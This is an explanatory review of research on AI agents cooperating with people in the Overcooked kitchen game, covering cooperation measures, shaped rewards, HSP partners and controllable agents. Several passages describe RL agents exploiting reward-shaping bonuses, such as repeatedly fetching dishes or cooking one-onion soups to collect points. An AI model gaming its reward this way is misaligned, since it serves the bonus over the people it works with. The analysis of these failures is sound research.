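In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents ignored most of what people offered them. The best-scoring agent, COLE, delivered nearly four soups per game with its human partners, but on average only one soup in two involved a constructive pass. The correlation between score and constructive passes there was only 0.19.

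In Forced Coordination, the correlation was 0.81, and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation when the task requires it. The table suggests that the high correlation is mostly a consequence of the layout. Every soup there needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, which makes four passes, and the measure counts only objects that contribute to the goal. Teams therefore recorded almost exactly four constructive passes per soup with every agent, so the measure adds very little information beyond the number of soups.

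A low number of passes in Counter Circuit does not necessarily mean poor teamwork. Two cooks can divide the pots, stay out of each other's way and never exchange an onion. Ignored offers are better evidence of a problem, because a person who puts an onion down for a partner wastes a trip if the partner leaves it there.

Using a scripted partner removes the doubt about what the partner intended. Biswas and colleagues programmed one cook to do nothing but put onions on the counter in Counter Circuit, and left the cooking and serving to the agent. COLE ignored 89% of the offers and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup in any game. Yet with people, HSP averaged 41 points and FCP 23, probably because people, unlike the script, stopped passing onions when it didn't work and did more of the cooking themselves. The ordinary score gives the agent equal credit for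 those soups.

Agents paired with copies of themselves can also reach the same score in very different ways. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120 in self-play, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive passes per game and HSP averaged 1.8. Biswas and colleagues attribute the low figures to agents rarely trying cooperative strategies during training when they can also succeed alone. The cooks in the earlier onion-passing game settled on working alone for the same reason.

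People rated the agents more favorably than these counts would suggest. In Counter Circuit, participants were asked whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and their agreement was 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above the neutral 3, according to the 2025 version of the paper. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. It could equally mean that people noticed forms of cooperation that the measure doesn't count, such as making room.

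The figures need some caution because the two versions of the paper give different values for some results, including COLE's unproductive exchanges with people in Counter Circuit (3.29 and 6.29 per game). They also describe the goal as three soups in one place and one soup in another, though the best teams delivered six. The share of ignored offers in the table is the same in both versions.

Biswas and colleagues then turned their measure into a shaped reward. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP on the task reward plus 0.3 times a reward for constructive interdependence. Over 5 million steps, constructive passes rose steadily while task scores stayed about the same.

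This bonus has better safeguards than an ordinary event bonus, because a pass earns nothing unless the object helps to reach the goal. If each pass counts as one point, four passes add only 1.2 points to a soup's 20, so an agent has little reason to delay a soup for an extra pass. But the retrained agents were not tested with people. An agent that has learned to pass onions may leave them on the counter for a person who would rather fetch their own.

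### How a bonus could cost a person time

Event bonuses can encourage the habits described in earlier sections. The table shows how each habit could affect a human partner and separates what researchers have observed from what is only plausible.

| Habit | Why bonuses may encourage it | Possible cost to a person | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking a soup that matches no order | Lifting out any cooked soup earns 5 points | The pot is occupied | Agents do this with each other |
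| Extra dish pickups while a soup cooks | Each can earn 3 points | The agent blocks the path to the dishes or the pot | Agents block people's paths, but nobody has linked this to bonuses |
| Putting an onion in the nearest pot | The bonus is the same for every pot | Two pots are partly full and neither is cooking | Agents choose between pots in this way, but nobody has linked this to bonuses |
| Fetching a dish when the partner already has one | Both pickups may earn a bonus | One cook has to put a dish down before doing anything else | Researchers name it as a waste, without a measured cost |

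Of these, the occupied pot could lose a team the most points. Suppose a kitchen has one pot, and the agent starts cooking a single onion just as a person arrives with the second. Nobody can use the pot for the 20 steps of cooking, or for perhaps 10 more while somebody fetches a dish and removes the soup. A practised pair that makes a soup every 40 steps would lose three quarters of a soup, or 15 points. Urgun and Gungor's agents made hundreds of one-onion soups, but only with other agents, so the effect on a person is an inference.

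A habit that does no harm in training might still lead an agent to block a person's path later. An agent that picks up extra dishes while it waits has no reason to stop when the bonus fades, as long as its training partner has learned to walk around it. A person who hasn't learned to do so may need the tile the agent is standing on. Habits that do no harm with the training partner are the most likely to persist after the bonus fades, and nobody would notice them until the partner changed.

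Unneeded ingredients are hard to recognise because they look like progress. Zhang and colleagues describe a moment in Coordination Ring when one pot holds two onions, another holds one, and their agent is carrying an onion. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to add its onion to the closer pot, which holds one, because the partner will soon bring another. With a weaker partner, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete the soup there. A bonus for adding an onion is worth 3 points at either pot, and discounting slightly favours the closer one. An agent that follows the bonus may therefore spread onions across the pots even with a weaker partner, who most needs the agent to complete a soup.

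Whether a dish is a duplicate also depends on what the partner is doing. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes it as inefficient for both players to fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. Under Carroll and colleagues' rule, the second dish earns the same bonus as the first.

To find out whether these habits slow people down, researchers would have to measure more than the number of soups. Game recordings already show when a person tried to move and couldn't, or stood waiting with an onion beside a full pot. Questionnaires can add what the recordings miss, as when Zhang and colleagues asked people whether the agent "frequently got in my way" and whether its behaviour was frustrating.

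### What recent studies vary

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only the shaped reward and then tested the resulting agents with people. Researchers usually compare whole training methods without examining the shaped reward separately.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 73 participants each played 200 steps with six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent that scored highest with people had trained in many kitchens with many partners and had also learned to predict what would happen next. Participants found it less frustrating and less often in their way than the other five. This shows that a different training method can make an agent easier for people to work with, but the study did not compare different bonuses.

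Other recent studies of Overcooked also compare methods. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people play with six agents in two of the harder kitchens. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) recruited 119 people to play with three agents, and slowed the agents to the speed of an average player. This precaution is useful because a very fast agent can raise the team's score without coordinating with anyone.

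Ahmad and colleagues' study, which compared two agents, IAD and HiPT, comes closer to answering the question. During training, both agents could earn 3 points for putting an onion in a pot, and IAD also received an intrinsic reward for making its styles of play distinct. Ahmad and colleagues reduced the weight on the intrinsic reward from 1 to 0.05 but never to zero. IAD scored higher than HiPT with people in every kitchen, by 30% to 75% according to the table of results, although the text gives 22% to 47%. However, HiPT has an extra reward of its own and a different rule for switching styles, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from IAD's intrinsic reward.

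Some designers try to stop agents from repeating an action just to collect its bonus. *NestRL* (2026), which trains agents for a version of Overcooked with several recipes, awards 0.5 points for using an object, 1 for advancing a recipe and 10 for a finished dish, but nothing for using the same object again. This rule should prevent the simplest loops. Showing that it also makes the agent a better partner for people would require a comparison with an agent trained without it.

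Studies of other shared tasks also don't isolate the effect of reward shaping. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), 12 people took tools from a robot that used two different methods to decide how to present each tool. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) had 20 participants and compared an autonomous robot with one that a person controlled remotely. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) uses a game in which a person and an agent herd targets into an enclosure, but the policies it compares differ in much more than their shaping bonuses.

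The experiments that isolate the effect of shaping used artificial partners instead of people. This is true of the comparison of agents with and without bonuses in *CooT* and of Urgun and Gungor's test of who receives the credit. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) comes closest to isolating shaping in a study with people. Its 59 participants compared a self-play agent with one whose event bonuses had varied at random during training. But varying the bonuses also exposed that agent to a wider range of partner behaviour, which could improve its teamwork even if the bonuses themselves taught it some bad habits.

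## Using different shaped rewards to produce different partners

A bonus that leads an agent to fetch dishes all game is a fault if the agent is supposed to make soup. The same fault can be useful in a training partner, because people also do things that don't raise the score. A designer can therefore give each partner its own bonuses so that the partners develop different habits, then train the final agent to earn the task reward with all of them.

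Yu, Gao and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They illustrate the need for it with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points but a mixture is worth nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup scores better. They first tried fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains partners by self-play from different random seeds and saves copies at several stages of training. All of these partners made onion soup, so the final agent never trained with one that cooked tomatoes. When a partner put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and spoiled the soup.

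### Partners with random tastes

HSP has five steps:

1. Draw a random weight for each of several events. Together these weights are the partner's hidden reward.
2. Train the partner on its hidden reward, alongside a second agent that learns to earn as much task reward as it can with this partner.
3. Repeat this 36 times and keep the 18 partners whose behaviour differs most.
4. Add 18 partners that trained on the ordinary reward. These are early, middle and final copies of six policies from MEP, a method that rewards a group of agents for behaving differently from one another.
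5. Train the final agent for 100 million steps with partners drawn at random from these 36. It has a memory of the current game, so it can adjust to what its partner has done so far.

The table gives the possible weights in the three kitchens where the cooks make only onion soup.

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
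| Putting an onion into a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Lifting a cooked soup out of the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The task reward itself | 0, 1 |

These values allow 216 combinations. In half of them the partner earns nothing from the task reward, and in a quarter it also loses 10 points whenever it delivers a soup.

A partner that earns the task reward may still neglect the task. Suppose it gets 10 points for each dish it takes from the dispenser and the full 20 for each soup. If the pair makes a soup every 40 steps, with one dish each, the partner earns 30/40, or 0.75 points, per step. If it instead takes a dish every four steps and leaves it on a counter, it earns 2.5 points per step until the counters are full. A designer would normally try to prevent this loop, but here it leaves dishes on the counters, as real players also do. Gessler and colleagues played with the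 agents from the 2019 user study and found that dishes left on several counters could stop the agents from making progress, even in Cramped Room. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

To choose the 18 partners, the program counts how often each event happens in each candidate's games. It starts with one candidate and repeatedly adds the one whose counts differ most from those of the partners already chosen.

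Yu and colleagues' own comparison doesn't fit well with their conclusion that near-duplicates make the final agent worse. When they kept all 36 biased partners as well as the 18 from MEP, the agent's average score with a clone of human play fell from about 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit and from 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring. With the same 36 and none from MEP, it scored about 97 and 158. The duplicates were present both times, so something else must have contributed to the larger drop.

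### Clones, scripts and sixty volunteers

HSP had little advantage with cloned human models. It scored about 4% more than the best alternative in Asymmetric Advantages and roughly the same as MEP in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

Scripted partners with strong habits produced much larger differences. In Distant Tomato, with a script that only put tomatoes into pots, HSP averaged 278 points and the other methods between 16 and 23. In Counter Circuit, with a script that kept leaving dishes on the counters, HSP averaged 79 and the others between 53 and 57. The agent can therefore handle extreme habits that its particular training partners didn't have, but these tests don't measure how common such habits are among people.

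Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played the game. The volunteers first tried the four agents freely and ranked them by how helpful they were. Each person then played 24 games with instructions to score as highly as possible. The table averages the scores over the two starting positions. TrajeDi is another method that trains a group of partners to behave differently from one another.

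| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP's clearest gains were about one soup per game in Counter Circuit and about three in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and several recipes. In Many Orders, the HSP agent took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the other agents took about 2 or fewer and mostly used the pot in front of them. In Counter Circuit, the HSP agent passed more onions across the counter, but according to the project page for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, an HSP agent at the bottom of the kitchen tends to leave for the top after passing three.

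HSP had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method. It still behaved as intended, correctly adding a tomato to a partner's pot 1.4 times per game, which the other agents never did, and spoiling fewer tomato soups. But people who were trying to score highly had good reason to cook onions, so the ability to help with tomatoes was of little use.

In this kitchen, the final HSP agent was also rewarded directly for using tomatoes, so its skill with them didn't come from varied partners alone. It earned 10 points for taking a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't already carrying one, and 5 points for adding a tomato to the right pot. The weight on these bonuses fell only to one half during training. The other methods apparently trained with the same bonuses, but an agent whose partners never cook tomatoes has almost no chance to earn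 them. The varied partners therefore mattered, but the study doesn't show that they would have been enough without the bonuses.

People ranked HSP as the most helpful agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP first. With 12 people per kitchen, a few different opinions could change these rankings. The paper also reports exactly the same average score and standard deviation for HSP and TrajeDi in one position in Asymmetric Advantages, which looks like a copying error. The scores didn't carry over to Biswas and colleagues' study, where participants averaged only 41 points with HSP in Counter Circuit, compared with 157 here.

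### What the cloned models miss

One reason to invent partners is that clones of recorded people show only some of the ways people play. For every recorded game, Yu and colleagues measured the share of the onions in the pots that one player had put there and the share of the soups that player had delivered. They did the same for games between clones. The human games ranged from players who did nearly all the cooking to players who did nearly all the serving, and the clones' games covered only part of that range.

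The clones learn from very few games. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same public recordings, trained their clones on 9 to 14 games per kitchen and built separate test clones from only 3 to 5, with 3 for Forced Coordination. The recordings may also be a poor sample of how people prefer to play. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* suggests that the game ran too fast for the players to react in time. If so, a clone learns to imitate late reactions as if the player had intended them. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) cites the clones' limited abilities as the reason for adding a second test with skilled artificial partners.

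In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared clones with partners trained on random event weights as test partners for agents. They ranked five training methods by their scores with people, with clones and with event-weighted partners. In Coordination Ring, the rankings from clones and from event-weighted partners each had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. In Counter Circuit, the ranking from event-weighted partners matched the human ranking exactly, while the ranking from clones had a correlation of 0.60 with it. HSP came first with people, but with clones it came third and MEP came first.

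This is the best available evidence that event weights capture something about human partners, but it comes from only five methods in two kitchens. Self-play came last in every ranking, so the comparison effectively tests only the order of the other four. Event-weighted partners may also favour HSP, which trains with partners of the same kind. In Coordination Ring, they ranked it one place higher than people did.

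Wang and colleagues also improved the choice of partners. Two partners can behave differently and still need the same response. For example, one partner may put every onion in a pot and another may start by arranging them on a counter, but both need somebody to fetch a dish and serve. The program compares the agents that learned to play well with each partner, and picks partners that need different responses. Every partner keeps the task reward so that none sabotages the game. Researchers still test new agents this way, as *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* did in October 2026.

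Clones can be useful for training despite their poor coverage. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that a clone reproduces only some of the recorded styles of play. Yet in its study with 80 people, an agent trained with a clone did better in the harder of two kitchens than agents trained with FCP, MEP or another group of simulated partners. An agent can evidently learn something from a few human games that it doesn't learn from many artificial partners.

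### Ten sets of bonuses and a vote

Partners may also share the same task reward but have different bonuses because different designers trained them. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, studied this problem with six bonuses. Three rewarded events: putting an ingredient in a pot, taking a dish and taking a soup. The other three rewarded being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. Each bonus could have a weight from 0 to 10, and they chose ten sets of weights in each of four ways:

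- **Random:** every weight is a random number in the range.
- **Stratified grid:** for each bonus, the program divides the range into ten bands, takes one value from each band and combines the values at random, so the ten sets cover the whole range.
- **Surrogate network:** a small neural network learns from 41 earlier training runs to predict the task score from the six weights. It then rates 1,000 random sets, and the ten with the best predictions go forward.
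- **Language model:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the same 41 results and part of the game's code, and proposes ten sets that should score well and lead to different policies.

For each set of weights, they trained a group of agents with TrajeDi for 100 million steps, along with one agent that learned to play well with the whole group. The ten agents trained this way formed an ensemble. At every step, each agent proposed an action, and the ensemble took the most common choice.

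The test partners were agents trained by an ordinary method, with unfamiliar random weights on the same six bonuses. The table shows the average task score in the three kitchens. Spread is the standard deviation of the weights, averaged over the six bonuses, and coverage is the average share of the range from 0 to 10 that the ten sets spanned.

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_s | Spread | Coverage |
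|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 | 2.29 | 63% |
| Stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 | 2.95 | 97% |
| Language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 | 3.06 | 83% |
| Random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 | 3.24 | 92% |
| TrajeDi, ten agents voting, same bonuses | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 | – | – |
| HSP, one agent | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 | – | – |
| TrajeDi, one agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 | – | – |

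Varying the bonuses helped even when they were chosen at random, but about 40% of the total improvement came from having ten agents vote. Averaged over the kitchens, a single TrajeDi agent scored 19 points, and ten voting agents with identical bonuses scored 46. Random bonuses raised this to 63, and the two best methods reached 87. Voting also makes the comparison with HSP unfair, because Powell and colleagues tested HSP as a single agent.

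Ranking the four methods by the spread of their weights exactly reverses their ranking by average score, so greater diversity did not predict a better score. Coverage didn't predict the scores either, because the surrogate network had the lowest coverage and the grid had the highest, yet they tied for first place. Four methods are too few to conclude that diversity does harm, and a set of bonuses can be varied simply because some of them are bad.

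The figures for the grid also don't match its description. If ten values are drawn one from each of ten equal bands between 0 and 10, their average must lie between 4.5 and 5.5. But a more detailed table in the same paper gives averages of 3.5 and 3.8 for two of the bonuses. It also gives the grid an overall spread of 3.24, the same as for random choice. Either the grid did not work as described or the table contains errors.

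The surrogate network's weights are consistent with what we know about loops, although it had information only about which weights had gone with high scores. Its average weights for the three events were all above 9, but its average for being close to a pot was only 1.3. An agent can keep collecting a bonus for closeness by standing still, but it can put only a few onions in a pot before somebody has to deal with the soup.

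No people took part in the experiment. The test partners' weights applied to the same six bonuses as the training weights and came from the same range. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can work with other designers' agents, but provides little evidence about human partners.

### Letting people set the weights

McDonald and Gonzalez trained a single policy with many different sets of bonuses. At the start of each training game, the program drew random weights for three events: delivering a soup, putting an onion in a pot and putting a soup in a dish. The agent received these weights as an input and earned rewards according to them, so it learned a different way of playing for each combination. After training, changing the weights changes the agent's behaviour without further learning.

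The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each delivery earns both players 1 point. With a weight of 1 for onions, the three onions for one soup earn the agent three times as much as the delivery. With a weight of −1 for deliveries, the penalty cancels the agent's point when it delivers the soup itself, but it still gets a point when its partner delivers, so it still has a reason to help make soup.

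In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with a self-play agent in 45-second games, making two comparisons in each of the five standard kitchens. All the weights were zero, and participants could not see or change them. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups in four kitchens, and most people preferred it there. Forced Coordination was the exception on both measures. In that kitchen, the three events all happen on the side with the pots, so random weights produced varied cooks but not varied suppliers for the agent to train with. The person in the study was always the supplier, so the training had not prepared the agent for different partners.

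In the second experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with an agent whose settings they chose, three with an agent whose fixed settings they could see, and three with an agent whose settings were hidden. When choosing settings, players could encourage, discourage or leave neutral two behaviours, putting onions in pots and serving soups. They then chose a type of partner for a tenth round, and most picked the one they could control.

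After each round, people rated their partner on a 21-point scale. At equal scores, they rated the controllable agent 1.55 points more effective and 1.39 points more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. In the same analysis, each extra soup raised these ratings by about 1.25 points, so control raised them slightly more than one extra soup per round did. The controllable agent was also more predictable than the hidden one, but no more so than the agent with fixed, visible settings. People apparently found the agent easier to predict when they could see its settings, whether or not they had chosen them.

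Giving people control also raised their expectations. When people thought an agent had not followed its settings, they rated it less effective and less enjoyable, and their ratings dropped more if they had chosen the settings themselves.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability over points. But people had only three rounds to try the nine combinations before making their final choice. Some may not have known which one scored best, or may have wanted one job for themselves.

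### Are human habits preferences over events?

HSP and the controllable agent describe differences between players as different weights on a short list of events. In HSP the weights represent the partner's tastes, and in the controllable agent they represent what the person wants from the agent. Powell and colleagues use such weights to describe how partners were trained. When applied to people, the approach assumes that they play differently mainly because they like different events.

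Yu and colleagues support this with a proof that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it the partner's best policy. A simple case shows why this is true. Let π(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in situation s, and assume that every action has some chance. Give the partner the reward

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s),

together with an entropy bonus of weight α. If the partner chooses actions with probabilities d(a), its average reward on that step, including the bonus, is

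−α Σ d(a) log [d(a)/π(a | s)].

This is never above zero, and it equals zero only if d matches the person's probabilities, so copying the person is the best policy in every situation.

But this reward contains the person's entire way of playing, with a separate number for every action in every situation. The proof gives no reason to think that six weights on events would be enough. It also covers only people whose play depends on the current situation alone, so it excludes anyone who learns during the game or changes their mind.

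The most obvious omission from the table of events is movement, such as walking clockwise, giving way or keeping out of a corner. In Coordination Ring, people complained most about blocked paths, and HSP had no advantage in score. Its largest gains came in Many Orders and Counter Circuit, where the difficulty is choosing which pots to use and where to put the onions. We would expect this pattern if event weights cover some human habits and miss others. However, the HSP agent did make way for people in Coordination Ring, so varied partners may teach some flexibility that the listed events don't cover.

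Event weights also leave out reaction time. A slow player may leave a soup in the pot because they haven't noticed it, not because they dislike serving. In earlier tests, people felt uncomfortable with an agent much faster than themselves, so Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's moves. This brought the agent's speed closer to a human's, but the training partners still responded to every change immediately.

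People also learn as they play. Most of the volunteers were new to the game and played 24 scored games, so they probably played differently by the end. HSP's biased partners use networks without memory and stop learning before the final agent meets them. The early copies from MEP represent unskilled players, but each copy's skill stays the same throughout a game.

Even an agent that tries to identify its partner's type can have trouble when the partner changes its mind. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* describes an agent, TALENTS, that sorts recorded play into several types and keeps a probability for each. Suppose there are two types that start out equally likely, and for 100 steps one gives the partner's moves twice the probability that the other does. The odds in its favour reach 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and if the partner then switches, the agent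 needs another 100 steps of equally strong evidence to change its estimate. TALENTS avoids this by spreading a small share of the probability evenly across all types at every step. If that share is 1%, the less likely type never falls below 0.5%, and the agent needs only about eight steps of such evidence to change its estimate.

When the researchers switched the partner halfway through a game, a version without this correction kept responding to the old partner and scored lower in the second half. Both partners were artificial, each with its own event weights. TALENTS scored higher with people than two other agents did, but the study didn't test what happened when a person changed strategy. *CooT* adds each game to its record of the partner only when the game ends, so it is better suited to a partner who changes between games than to one who changes during a game.

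Liang and colleagues generate partners without choosing the events in advance. They train a model on recorded games to summarise each player's style in a short list of numbers, which can reflect skill and reaction speed as well as preferences, and then vary those numbers to create new partners. Their best agent, which learned from both simulated and human games, scored 60% more with people than the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43% more in a kitchen with two ingredients. But the model can only vary what its recordings contain. When the recordings came from simulated players who never used tomatoes, the agent didn't learn to use them either.

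HSP could also work because its partners put the final agent in unfamiliar situations. A partner that covers the counters with dishes teaches the agent to cope with covered counters, whether or not any person likes fetching dishes. Gessler and colleagues found that agents coordinate better after practising in unfamiliar situations, which makes this explanation plausible. To test it, researchers could train one agent with HSP's partners and another with ordinary partners, but start the second agent's games from situations that HSP's partners had created. If both agents did equally well with people, the benefit would come from the situations. If the first did better, the partners' habits would matter too. Researchers could then check whether weights estimated from half of a person's games predict what that person does in the other half.
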